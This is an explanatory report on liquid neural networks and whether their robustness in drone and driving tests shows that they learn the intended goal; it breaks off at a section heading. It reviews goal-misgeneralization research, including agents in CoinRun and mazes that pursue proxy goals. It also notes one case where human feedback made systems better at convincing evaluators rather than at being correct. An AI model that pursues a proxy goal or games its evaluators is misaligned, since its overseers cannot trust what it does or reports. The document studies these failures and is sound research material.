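# Liquid neural networks and whether they learn the intended goal under distribution shift

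## What liquid networks are and what is claimed for them

Liquid neural networks are small recurrent networks whose cells speed up or slow down depending on their input. A recurrent network carries a memory from one moment to the next, which suits it to sequential data such as video frames. Researchers at MIT, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and TU Wien, including Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and Daniela Rus, derived the design from a simplified model of nerve cells in small animals. They have since used it to steer cars and drones.

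The boldest claim for liquid networks comes from a drone experiment. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023), Chahine, Hasani and colleagues trained six kinds of network to fly a drone towards a target in a wood, then tested them in places that were not in the training data. They report that the liquid networks learned to "drop irrelevant features" and that this degree of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks".

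If that is right, it bears on a general problem in machine learning. Training rewards a network for matching its examples, and many different rules match the same examples equally well. Besides the rules the designer intended, these include rules that rely on incidental features of the place the data came from, which fail when the place changes. The usual remedies are more varied data or extra supervision, both of which take extra work. A type of cell that made training more likely to find the intended rule, with no change to the data, would be an easier and rather surprising remedy.

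In 2020, before the drone flights, the same group trained a liquid network to keep a car in its lane. Hasani said in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the networks concentrate on the curbside and the horizon, and that this behaviour is "unique among artificial intelligence systems". In *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, a review comparing liquid networks with older recurrent ones, Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025) write that liquid networks have significant potential for working outside the training distribution. They suggest that the adaptive speed of the cells may be the key reason.

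When the drone study came out, Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London, called the performance remarkable in MIT EECS's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, but added the condition "if these results are confirmed in other experiments". In the same article, Hasani described the test scenarios as controlled and straightforward.

### Learning from a pilot, flying alone

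In the drone study, a human pilot flew a drone in different seasons towards five objects in a wood, including a camping chair and a storage box. The researchers recorded the camera images and the pilot's commands, then trained each network to produce the commands from the images, penalising the squared difference between the two. This is behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation learning. Training included no reward for reaching a target and no labels showing where the target was in the image, so the networks could learn about the target only from the pairs of images and commands.

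To convey the task better, Chahine and colleagues also created artificial flights. They repeatedly cropped a single image containing the target, each time with a smaller window centred closer to the target. Played in order, the crops look like a flight in which the target moves to the middle of the frame and grows. A formula set the commands. The turning command, for example, was 0.01 times the horizontal distance in pixels between the target and the centre of the frame, so a chair 50 pixels to one side gave a command of 0.5. They ended the sequences with still frames and a command of zero, to teach the drone to stop. The artificial flights made the training set more than two and a half times as large. For the final tests, the researchers fine-tuned the networks on only one target, a red camping chair.

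A network that closely matches recorded commands may still fly badly. In a recording, the next image is the same whatever the network outputs, but in flight, a command slightly too far to the left produces a view that the pilot never had. That makes the network's next command a little worse, and the errors compound. This is why closed-loop tests, in which the network's own actions determine what it sees next, are important. In the driving study, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) found that an LSTM, the standard gated recurrent network and the main rival throughout this literature, did best on recorded driving data but failed to drive properly once there were disturbances in the environment.

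The drone study also tested the networks in new places. As well as the wood where the pilot had flown, the researchers used a neighbouring part of it, a lawn at MIT with buildings in view, and a brick patio where they had set out other chairs, some of them red. Such a difference between the conditions in training and in use is called a distribution shift. On the lawn, for example, the better of the two liquid networks reached the chair in 90% of its attempts and the LSTM in 62.5%.

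Distribution shift is a problem for networks that have learned a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right action in training but that the designer did not mean the network to use. In an example from Chahine and colleagues, the images showed forward motion whenever the pilot flew forward, so a network could learn to command forward flight whenever the images already show it. That rule fits long stretches of the recordings but has nothing to do with the chair. A drone that followed it would keep going once it was moving and might never set off from rest. Chahine and colleagues argue that a network that has learned the task must respect the fact that the drone's state causes the images and not the reverse. It must also tie its motion to the target and not to other scenery that happened to appear with it. They judge that, with the extra training data, almost all the networks avoided the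 forward-motion error, but many failed to tie their motion to the target.

The word "exclusive" is relative to four competitors: the LSTM; the ODE-RNN and the GRU-ODE, which also contain differential equations, but not the liquid ones; and a temporal convolutional network, which has no recurrent memory and instead slides filters along the time axis. The claim therefore covers six architectures, including the liquid networks, on one family of tasks. It is still interesting, partly because the ODE-RNN and the GRU-ODE also run in continuous time.

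### The equation of one cell

Each of the six networks had a vision head, made of convolutional layers, that turned every camera image into 128 numbers, and a recurrent core that turned the stream of those numbers into flight commands. The head had the same design in all six networks, and only the core's design differed. But the two parts were trained together. The error at the output passed back through the core into the head, so a different core could lead the head to learn different filters. Chahine and colleagues base much of their explanation on this effect.

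The original liquid core is the liquid time-constant network, or LTC. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, define it by a differential equation for the state of each cell:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) · x + f · A

Here x is the cell's state, a single number that serves as its memory, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes with time t. The cell's basic time constant, τ (tau), sets how slowly the state fades when there is no input. The constant A sets the level towards which input drives the cell. The value f is the output of a small neural network that takes in the current input and the current states of the cells that feed this one. Training sets τ, A and the network's weights, which then stay fixed, while f keeps changing with its inputs.

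The equation is easier to read in the form from which the authors built it:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f · (A − x)

The first term is a leak that pulls the state back to zero. The second pulls it towards A with strength f. This is roughly how biologists describe a non-spiking nerve cell, in which charge leaks away through the membrane while an open synapse pulls the voltage towards a level characteristic of that synapse. In an ordinary continuous-time recurrent network, the second term would be f alone, so the input would push the state up or down but not affect how fast the cell settles. In the LTC, f also multiplies x, so the input changes that speed too.

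Suppose for a moment that f holds still. The state then approaches a resting level of f·A / (1/τ + f), and it does so with an effective time constant of τ / (1 + τf). The time constant is the time in which the state covers about 63% of the remaining distance. Take a cell with τ = 1 and A = 1:

- With weak drive, f = 0.2, the time constant is 1/1.2, or 0.83, and the resting level is 0.2/1.2, or 0.17.
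- With strong drive, f = 4, the time constant is 1/5, or 0.2, and the resting level is 4/5, or 0.8.

Strong input thus moves the cell further, and about four times faster. If f jumps from 0.2 to 4 while the cell is at rest at 0.17, the state reaches 0.57 after 0.2 units of time. If f drops back to 0.2 after the state has settled at 0.8, the state takes 0.83 units to fall to 0.40. The cell therefore responds quickly to a strong signal and decays slowly after the signal ends. An ordinary continuous-time cell with τ = 1 would settle at 0.2 and at 4 under the same two inputs, with a time constant of 1 in both directions.

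Hasani and colleagues prove two limits on this behaviour, assuming f is a sigmoid, a bounded S-shaped function. The effective time constant stays between τ / (1 + τW) and τ, where W is an upper bound on the size of f. The state stays in the range between zero and the extreme values of A, so the cell in the example stays between 0 and 1 whatever the input. This is useful for a controller because a glare of sunlight or a burst of noise cannot make its internal state grow without limit. The guarantee covers only the size of the state, so a cell can still respond to the wrong part of the picture.

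As Zong and colleagues correctly explain, the weights inside f stay fixed after training, as in an ordinary recurrent network, while the output of f varies. A liquid network therefore does not keep learning after deployment. Popular accounts sometimes read more into the word "liquid" than the equation supports. MIT EECS, for example, wrote that a liquid network's parameters can change over time, in contrast to networks that learn only during training.

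An LSTM also has a kind of input-dependent speed. At every step, the network recomputes its forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory survives. Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, that this gate can be read as an adaptive time constant. The memory lasts almost indefinitely when the gate is near 1, and the cell resets at once when it is near 0. Unlike an LSTM, the LTC couples speed and resting level through the same f, but the two designs are more similar than the biological vocabulary suggests.

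On a computer, somebody has to solve the differential equation. The LTC equations are stiff, meaning that some parts change so much faster than others that common solvers need a very large number of steps. Hasani and colleagues therefore wrote their own solver, which replaces the state after a short interval Δt by

(x + Δt · f · A) / (1 + Δt · (1/τ + f))

and repeats this several times for each new input. For the cell above, at 0.17 when f jumps to 4, one step of 0.1 gives 0.38 and two steps of 0.05 give 0.39. The exact answer is 0.42. More steps bring the result closer and take longer, which is the main practical drawback of the LTC.

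### The closed-form version

The closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC, does away with the solver. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, give its state directly as a formula:

x(t) = σ(−f·t) · g + [1 − σ(−f·t)] · h

The letters f, g and h now stand for three small neural networks, which share their first layers and all read the current input and the previous state. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so σ(−f·t) can act as a gate, setting the weight on g's output and leaving the remainder for h's. At t = 1, f = 0.2 gives g a weight of 0.45, so the new state is close to an even mixture. With f = 4, the weight is 0.02, and the new state is almost entirely h. As in the LTC, f controls how quickly the cell moves from one state to another, but a single evaluation replaces the repeated solver steps.

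On a benchmark for predicting the motion of a simulated walking robot, the CfC was about ten times as fast as the LTC, taking 0.08 minutes for each pass through the data compared with 0.78. Its error was also slightly lower (0.643 against 0.662).

The drone study treats the LTC and the CfC as one family, and the CfC did best in most of its tests, so it matters how much of the LTC survives in the CfC. Hasani and colleagues start the derivation from a single LTC cell with one input and no connection to itself. To make the equation solvable, they add a term that sets the resting level to A whatever the input. In the worked example, the resting levels of 0.17 and 0.8 would both become 1, while the two time constants would stay the same. They then approximate the one remaining integral and prove that the error is at most the initial distance between the state and A, a limit that shrinks exponentially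 over time. They acknowledge that the added term may look like a profound change, but report that when they put the parameters of a trained driving network into the approximate solution, its output followed that of the original equations with a mean squared error of 0.006.

Trained unchanged, that solution would have suffered from vanishing gradients, where the error signal fades before it reaches the weights it should correct. The CfC therefore replaces the exponential decay with a sigmoid, replaces the constants with the networks g and h, and adds the second gate, 1 − σ. Each change has a sensible engineering reason, but together they make the CfC a new recurrent cell based on the LTC. Mathematical results about the LTC, such as the proof that LTCs are causal models, therefore do not automatically apply to the CfC.

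Time also has an odd role in the formula. *MTLiquid* (2026), which applies CfCs to health monitoring, describes time, t, as just another input to the gate, which makes the cell convenient for measurements that arrive at irregular intervals. Camera frames, by contrast, arrive at a fairly steady rate. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) leaves t out of the CfC and treats the former time constant as an adaptive gate, which raises the question of what continuous time adds in such cases.

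### Worm-like wiring, and how small "compact" is

The equations describe individual cells but don't specify how they connect. In the driving and drone experiments, the connections follow a pattern called a neural circuit policy, or NCP, modeled on the nervous system of the nematode *C. elegans*. The worm's circuits run from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to the motor neurons that move its muscles. An NCP copies these four layers. Sensory cells receive the features from the vision head, the signal passes through the two middle layers, and the motor cells output the steering or flight command. The connections are sparse, so each cell receives input from only some of the cells that could connect to it.

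Lechner and colleagues' lane-keeping network had 19 neurons, 32 input features and 253 synapses. Connecting every feature to every neuron, and every neuron to itself and every other neuron, would have taken 969 synapses. In the drone study, "NCP" means this sparse wiring with LTC cells, and "CfC" means the same kind of wiring with closed-form cells. Neither liquid network uses dense wiring, and the study includes no LSTM with the worm's wiring, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the cells from that of the wiring.

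Their developers regularly call these networks compact, which is accurate for the recurrent core. Each synapse in an LTC has only a few parameters, so 253 synapses have on the order of a thousand. Hasani and colleagues report that the recurrent part of the CfC version of the driving network had about 4,000 trainable parameters.

*Biologically-inspired Neural Networks for Self-Driving Cars*, an explanatory article on the 2020 driving experiment, puts the whole system, including the vision head, at about 75,000 parameters. If so, well over nine tenths of them lie outside the 19 neurons of the control network. The size comparisons that accompanied the experiment also cover different parts of the system. Synced (2020) reported that the full NCP system, from camera to steering wheel, was 63 times smaller than the leading convolutional network, which would give that network nearly five million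 parameters. It also reported that the NCP control network alone was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's.

This distinction matters because the claim under examination is about what a network ignores. Each camera image in the drone study measured 144 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 110,592 numbers, and the head, an ordinary convolutional network, reduced these to 128 features. The head therefore discards nearly all the visual detail before the 19 liquid neurons receive anything, so they do not pick the chair out of the landscape on their own. They can still give little weight to some of the 128 features, and during training they can influence which features the head learns to extract.

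### Liquid AI's language models

The name has since spread to much larger systems. Liquid AI, a company that several of the same researchers founded, sells Liquid Foundation Models, which process text, images and speech. According to the company's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the models of that generation have 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters and consist mostly of gated short convolutions, which mix each word with its near neighbours, plus a minority of attention blocks of the kind found in other language models. The 1.2-billion-parameter model, for example, has attention in six of its 16 layers. The company chose this design through an automated search that measured quality, speed and memory use on actual phones and laptops. The candidates included CfC cells and Liquid-S4, a later relative of the LTC, but the search selected neither. Hasani and colleagues had already recommended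 transformers, the standard attention-based architecture, for language modelling wherever data and computing power are plentiful. Razzaq and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call LFM2 "liquid-inspired", and its convolution blocks do multiply their signals by gates that depend on the input. But its layers contain neither the LTC equation nor the CfC formula, so an LFM2 model's success or failure on a new kind of text is not evidence about whether liquid cells help a drone to ignore the background.

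### The argument in four steps

Chahine and colleagues say their main motivation was to find out whether a network trained only on unlabelled recordings of a task understands that task. They speak of "task understanding" where this report speaks of goals, and they do not set out their case as a formal argument. Their reasoning, and the conclusion a hopeful reader may draw from it, can be put in order as follows.

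1. **The networks transfer.** After imitation learning in one environment, liquid networks go on performing the task in closed-loop tests in very different environments, where other recurrent networks mostly fail.

2. **They transfer because they attend to task-relevant features.** The evidence for this consists largely of saliency maps, images that show which pixels contributed most to a network's internal activity. In the liquid networks' maps the chair stands out from the start of the flight; in the driving study the edge of the road and the horizon do.

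3. **The architecture causes this.** The authors offer two mechanisms. The liquid core, during training, biases the vision head towards more robust filters, and the liquid equations have the form of a causal model, which keeps the network on the task and off its surroundings.

4. **So the networks have learned the intended goal.** What they pursue in a new place is what the designer wanted, here flying to the chair, and not some other aim that happened to produce the same flights in the wood.

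## What it means for a network to learn the right goal

A drone's network turns images into commands and contains no written goal, so saying that it is flying to the chair describes what it does. The last step of the argument for liquid networks depends on that description staying true in places outside the training data. To check this, an observer needs a definition of a learned goal based only on behaviour. Two papers from 2022 each give one.

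### Competent, but at the wrong thing

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward R. After training, the agent acts in an environment that differs from the one it trained in. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent still acts capably but appears to pursue some other reward, R′, and so earns little of R. The researchers call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective, or in plainer words the intended goal and the learned goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal and may wander, freeze or crash.

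"Appears to pursue" is vague, so they compare two explanations of the path τ (tau) that the agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

The first line gives the probability of the path if something pursuing a goal produced it, averaged over the possible goals. The second gives the probability of the same path if a fixed rule with no goal produced it. The weights η (eta) express how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the first probability is higher than the second on average.

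Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. One policy walked reliably to the square where the goal had been in training. The log probability of its path was −14.1 under the first explanation and −30 under the second, so the policy was almost certainly goal-directed. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Its log probabilities were −72 and −69, which gave it only a 7% chance of being goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, so in practice people judge whether an agent is goal-directed by watching what it does.

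In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term without reference to reward, assuming only that training selects a function by some score on the training data. They call a model capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well, and they call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The condition about capabilities, an addition to the first definition, rules out cases such as a drone whose camera can no longer make out the chair in fog. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

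Their main example shows both kinds of failure in one agent. In a simulated 3D world, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. Goal misgeneralization occurred when the partner visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it past every obstacle, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. When the images were upside down, the same agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. The agent scored worse when it followed the bad partner than when it got stuck, and worse than an agent moving at random would have.

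Improving a system also affects the two failures differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a system that plans ahead with a model of the world. A better model should reduce capability failures, but if the system values the wrong outcomes, better planning helps it reach them more efficiently. The same could be true of a recurrent core that keeps a drone steady in unfamiliar surroundings, because steadier flight helps the drone reach whatever it has learned to fly to.

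Goal misgeneralization is also different from a badly chosen reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The fault was in the feedback, since the systems did well by its standard. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward, which is highly when the reward is misspecified and poorly in goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalises badly.

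### When there is no reward

The drones learned by imitation, so they had no reward to misgeneralize. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, the main objective of such a model is to replicate the expert's behaviour. In the wood, matching the pilot and reaching the chair were nearly the same goal. On a lawn where no pilot has flown, there are no commands to match, so someone has to define success separately.

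Shah and colleagues' definition still works in that case, and one of their examples comes close to imitation. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes high prices, night flights and, most of all, stops. Once, she chose a nonstop night flight at a price of 7 over a night flight with one stop at 4 and a day flight with one stop at 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. The weights +1, −5 and +2 give them 9, 1 and 3, so they predict the same choice, and they also predict the other choice in the training data. But an assistant that learned the second set of weights gives higher scores to expensive night flights, and it will book one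 when it can choose among several nonstop flights.

Anyone can look up the assistant's three weights, but a trained drone network has no such short list, so we have to infer its goal from where it flies. In imitation learning, a practical way to do this is to state the intended goal as a task ("fly to the chair"), change the surroundings, and see which task the network's behaviour accomplishes.

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) observe in *CIVIL* that a demonstration shows a robot what the human did but not why. If a coffee cup always stands next to a bowl, "reach for the cup" and "reach beside the bowl" fit the demonstrations equally well. In their experiments, robots trained with existing methods sometimes learned to rely on the bowl and could not make coffee once the bowl was gone. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*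 (2025) describes a similar problem in a two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one arm to the other. Without special measures, the robot's decisions depend on the surroundings as well as on the cube.

### Three drones and one red chair

Imagine three drones whose networks learned from recordings of a pilot flying to a red chair. Each now starts on an unfamiliar lawn with the chair in view.

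The first drone loses sight of the chair and drifts away. No goal explains where it ends up, and a slightly different start would have taken it somewhere else. This is a capability failure, so it doesn't show what goal the network would have pursued if it had kept the chair in sight.

The second drone hovers with the chair in the middle of its view and never approaches. It may have learned the wrong goal of keeping the chair in view. It may instead be applying a stopping rule too early, since the artificial flights in the drone study also taught the networks to stop. A network that outputs zeros whenever the light is unfamiliar would hover too, so a fixed rule explains this flight about as well as a goal does. Moving the chair would provide more evidence, because a drone that turns to follow it each time is at least tracking it.

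The third drone flies smoothly past the chair to a red litter bin, slows down and stops in front of it. It must pick out an object, centre it, approach and brake, just as it would to reach the chair. The goal "fly to the red thing" explains the whole flight. Of the three drones, only this one clearly shows a wrong goal, but a careful tester would still repeat the flight with the bin in other positions and check that the drone reaches the chair when there is no bin. The tester must also define the intended goal beforehand, because the designer might not object if the drone flew to a second red camping chair instead of a bin.

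A table of success rates would list all three flights as misses. To tell them apart, one has to know where the drones went.

Published work does not always apply the definition this strictly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralization in which an agent trains in a room where the goal is always in the top right corner and a patch of lava is always in the same place. When the goal or the lava moves, the agent gets stuck. This is a failure to generalise, but the agent would have to navigate competently to some other place, such as the old corner, to count as having learned a wrong goal under either of the 2022 definitions.

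### Coins, cheese and a yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues ran their best-known demonstrations in Procgen, a collection of simple video games that can generate endless new levels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random in the tests, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin.

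At least three goals fit the training levels: get the coin, get to the wall, or keep going right. To distinguish between the last two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 runs in which it got that far, so "keep going right" describes its behaviour best. The agent also had a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Because two parts of the same system learned different stand-ins for the coin, there is reason to be cautious about inferring a system's goal from the activity of one part.

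Each training level had its own layout of platforms and enemies, and this variety made the agent good at getting through levels. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent couldn't learn from the training levels which of the two was the goal. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests, and a higher percentage helped further.

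Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that contained an LSTM, whereas Langosco and colleagues had used a network without memory. The new agent made the same mistake. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, the agent scored almost as well in tests with an invisible coin as with a visible one, which suggests that it picked up coins only by running into them. Placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. A standard recurrent network therefore did not prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal, but a modest change to the training data did. Neither study tested a liquid network.

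In other games, a small change to the training was not enough. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

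A second maze experiment removed location as a possible cue by training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. The agent then faced mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. This cue-conflict test separates colour and shape, which coincided in training, to see which one the network follows. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Langosco and colleagues say this is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines and not gems, since the training reward was equally compatible with both goals.

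Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and traced the preference for colour over shape to the colour channel through which an agent had learned to detect the line. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could use either channel. The choice was arbitrary and could change if only the random number used to start training changed, so the preference is not evidence that networks generally favour colour over shape.

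### Two cues that always occur together

A very small example shows how training can end with no error and the wrong cue in charge. Suppose a learner has to produce a steering command equal to a target signal s, which is positive when the target is on the right and negative when it is on the left. In training, a background signal b always accompanies the target and is k times as strong, so b = k·s. The learner is linear, with one weight for each signal:

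output = w₁ · s + w₂ · b

The model has no training error whenever w₁ + k·w₂ = 1. For k = 3, this holds for the weights (1, 0), which use only the target, and (0, 1/3), which use only the background. Every point on the straight line between them also gives no training error.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to the strength of that weight's signal. The background is k times as strong, so w₂ changes k times as fast as w₁. If both weights start at zero, w₂ is always k times w₁. Putting w₂ = k·w₁ into the condition for zero error gives

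w₁ = 1/(1 + k²) and w₂ = k/(1 + k²)

The background contributes w₂ times k to the output, so its share of the response is k²/(1 + k²). That share is half at k = 1 and 90% at k = 3, where the weights are 0.1 and 0.3.

In training, with the target at s = 1 and the background at b = 3, the output is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, which is correct. If the background disappears, the output drops to 0.1 and the drone barely turns, which looks like a capability failure. If the target is on the left (s = −1) while the background is on the right (b = 3), the output is +0.8 and the drone turns firmly towards the background. The same weights can therefore look like either kind of failure, depending on the test.

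A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well. In this example, it comes from the zero starting weights, the training method and the relative strength of the signals. If an earlier stage of processing weakened the background to k = 1/3, the background's share would fall to 10% with the same recordings. In a drone, the vision head is such a stage, so an architecture could in principle change the learned goal even if the data stayed the same. Real networks are nonlinear and have far more than two cues, so the formula does not predict how any of them will behave.

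Different data would also help. If the training set includes even one example with the target present and the background absent, only the weights (1, 0) give zero error. But gradient descent can take a long time to reach them. If 1% of the examples are of this kind, the weights (0.1, 0.3) leave an average squared error of only 0.0081, compared with 1 at the start of training when s = 1. Gradient descent then removes the remaining error about 1,000 times more slowly than it removed the first part. If training stops when the error looks small, the learner will still mostly follow the background.

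### Rare exceptions, early habits and attempted remedies

Much the same happens in trained agents. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training sets in which a small share of levels separates the intended goal from a proxy goal that calls for the same behaviour in all the other levels. They prove that if this share is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best possible score, a policy that pursues the proxy can count as successfully trained. In their experiments, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced the wrong goal until the separating levels made up about 10% of the mixture in two environments and about 1% in a third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

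Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. It looks for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that the agent scores far below the best policy. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps presenting such levels. In theory, an agent that comes close to minimising its worst regret cannot have this kind of wrong goal. In the corner maze, all the versions they tried worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the two goals. The most advanced version, which had the exact best score for each level, worked in all three environments at every share above zero that they tested, down to one level in 100,000. When the same adversary had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment.

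This approach needs a reliable reward in the unusual levels. A drone that learns by imitation gets no reward, so somebody would have to fly it in the unusual places or label the target there. Dai and colleagues instead have a human teacher attach markers to the objects that matter, such as the cup, and describe the task in words. The robot uses both to filter its images during training and needs neither afterwards. It did better than robots trained with existing methods, especially in unfamiliar versions of the tasks.

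In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) got the extra information by having a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, compare pairs of runs through mazes with the cheese in random places. A reward based on its preferences improved the agent's later search for the cheese in seven of ten training set-ups. It did not help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place during training, where the mazes gave no way to tell the two goals apart.

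The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of them new. A single score for each object predicted which of the two would be chosen more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. This regularity gives some justification for speaking of goals outside the training data. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem.

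To explain the choices, Brown and Young built a model in which each feature of an object has a salience, meaning how strongly it affects learning. In the simplest case, an agent trains on one object with two features, of salience 1 and k. The agent then values an object with only the second feature at k²/(1 + k²) of the original's value, the same share as in the two-cue example. Features from the first stage of training also kept their value after the second, and sometimes held back the learning of new ones. If imitation learning works similarly, the drones' early training on five objects may have influenced what they flew to after fine-tuning on the red chair.

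Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. If the two goals call for very different behaviour in new situations, and the training method may return any agent that does as well as possible in training, then it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal in those situations.

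The result depends on the condition that the method may return *any* such agent. The two-cue learner does not meet this condition, because gradient descent from zero always arrives at the same pair of weights, even though infinitely many pairs give no error. The result would also not apply to a method with a strong enough bias towards the intended goal, and Shah and colleagues list a better understanding of inductive bias among the possible ways to prevent goal misgeneralization. The claim for liquid networks is, in effect, that their cells supply such a bias.

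## How well liquid networks transfer in flight tests

The first step of the argument is that liquid networks keep performing a task in places unlike those where they trained. Most of the evidence comes from three sets of drone tests, all by the group that invented the networks. The group ran the first set in simulation and the second with a real drone in a wood and on the MIT campus. In the third, it trained networks in a simulated room and tested them on a real lawn.

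### Simulated flights in fog and rain

In *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021), Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues trained five networks to fly a simulated drone from camera images alone. The liquid network was an NCP, which has LTC cells in the worm-like wiring. The others were an LSTM, an ODE-RNN, a CT-GRU (a gated recurrent network adapted to continuous time) and a plain convolutional network (CNN) with no memory. All five had a similar number of trainable parameters. They learned from demonstrations by a program that searched for a clear path, smoothed it into a curve and steered the drone along it.

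There were three tasks. In the first, the drone had to reach a red cube less than 25 metres away. In the second, it had to follow a moving marker, and in the third, which they call hiking, it had to visit a series of markers attached to obstacles. The training images all showed clear weather. Vorbach and colleagues then let each network fly 50 times in each of ten conditions, with these success rates:

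| Task and condition | CNN | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CT-GRU | NCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static target, clear | 36% | 24% | 18% | 40% | 48% |
| Static target, fog | 6% | 22% | 10% | 8% | 40% |
| Static target, light rain | 32% | 22% | 18% | 60% | 52% |
| Static target, heavy rain | 2% | 4% | 2% | 32% | 60% |
| Static target, view blocked at times | 4% | 20% | 24% | 28% | 32% |
| Chasing, clear | 50% | 66% | 52% | 38% | 78% |
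| Chasing, fog | 42% | 62% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Chasing, light rain | 54% | 56% | 62% | 48% | 84% |
| Chasing, heavy rain | 28% | 44% | 44% | 42% | 54% |
| Hiking, clear | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 30% |

The NCP came first in eight of the ten conditions. The CT-GRU did better at reaching the static target in light rain (60% to 52%), and the LSTM did better at chasing in fog (62% to 52%).

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The NCP reached the static target more often in heavy rain (60%) than in clear weather (48%), although heavy rain is unlikely to make a red cube easier to find. With 50 runs for each rate, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 10 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a 12-point gap. It could also easily produce the NCP's lead over the CT-GRU in clear weather (48% to 40%). The NCP's leads in hiking (30% to 4%) and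 in heavy rain with a static target (60% to 32%) are much harder to attribute to chance.

The study's text and table differ in two places. Vorbach and colleagues write that only the NCP ever completed the hiking task, but their table lists one success for the LSTM and two for the ODE-RNN. The CNN's result with a blocked view is 14% in the text and 4% in the table. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking.

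The networks' performance on recorded data poorly predicted their performance in flight. On hiking data from a simulated redwood forest, the ODE-RNN matched the demonstrations best, with an average loss of −0.90 (−1 is a perfect match), compared with −0.68 for the NCP. But in flight, the NCP completed the hike more than seven times as often as the ODE-RNN. Performance on recorded data was also a poor predictor in Lechner and colleagues' earlier driving study.

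Vorbach and colleagues attribute the NCP's higher success rate to the causal structure of its equations, but the success rates alone don't establish that cause. Fog and rain change the images, but the forest is still simulated, so these tests don't measure transfer to a real one.

### Forty flights in each of four places

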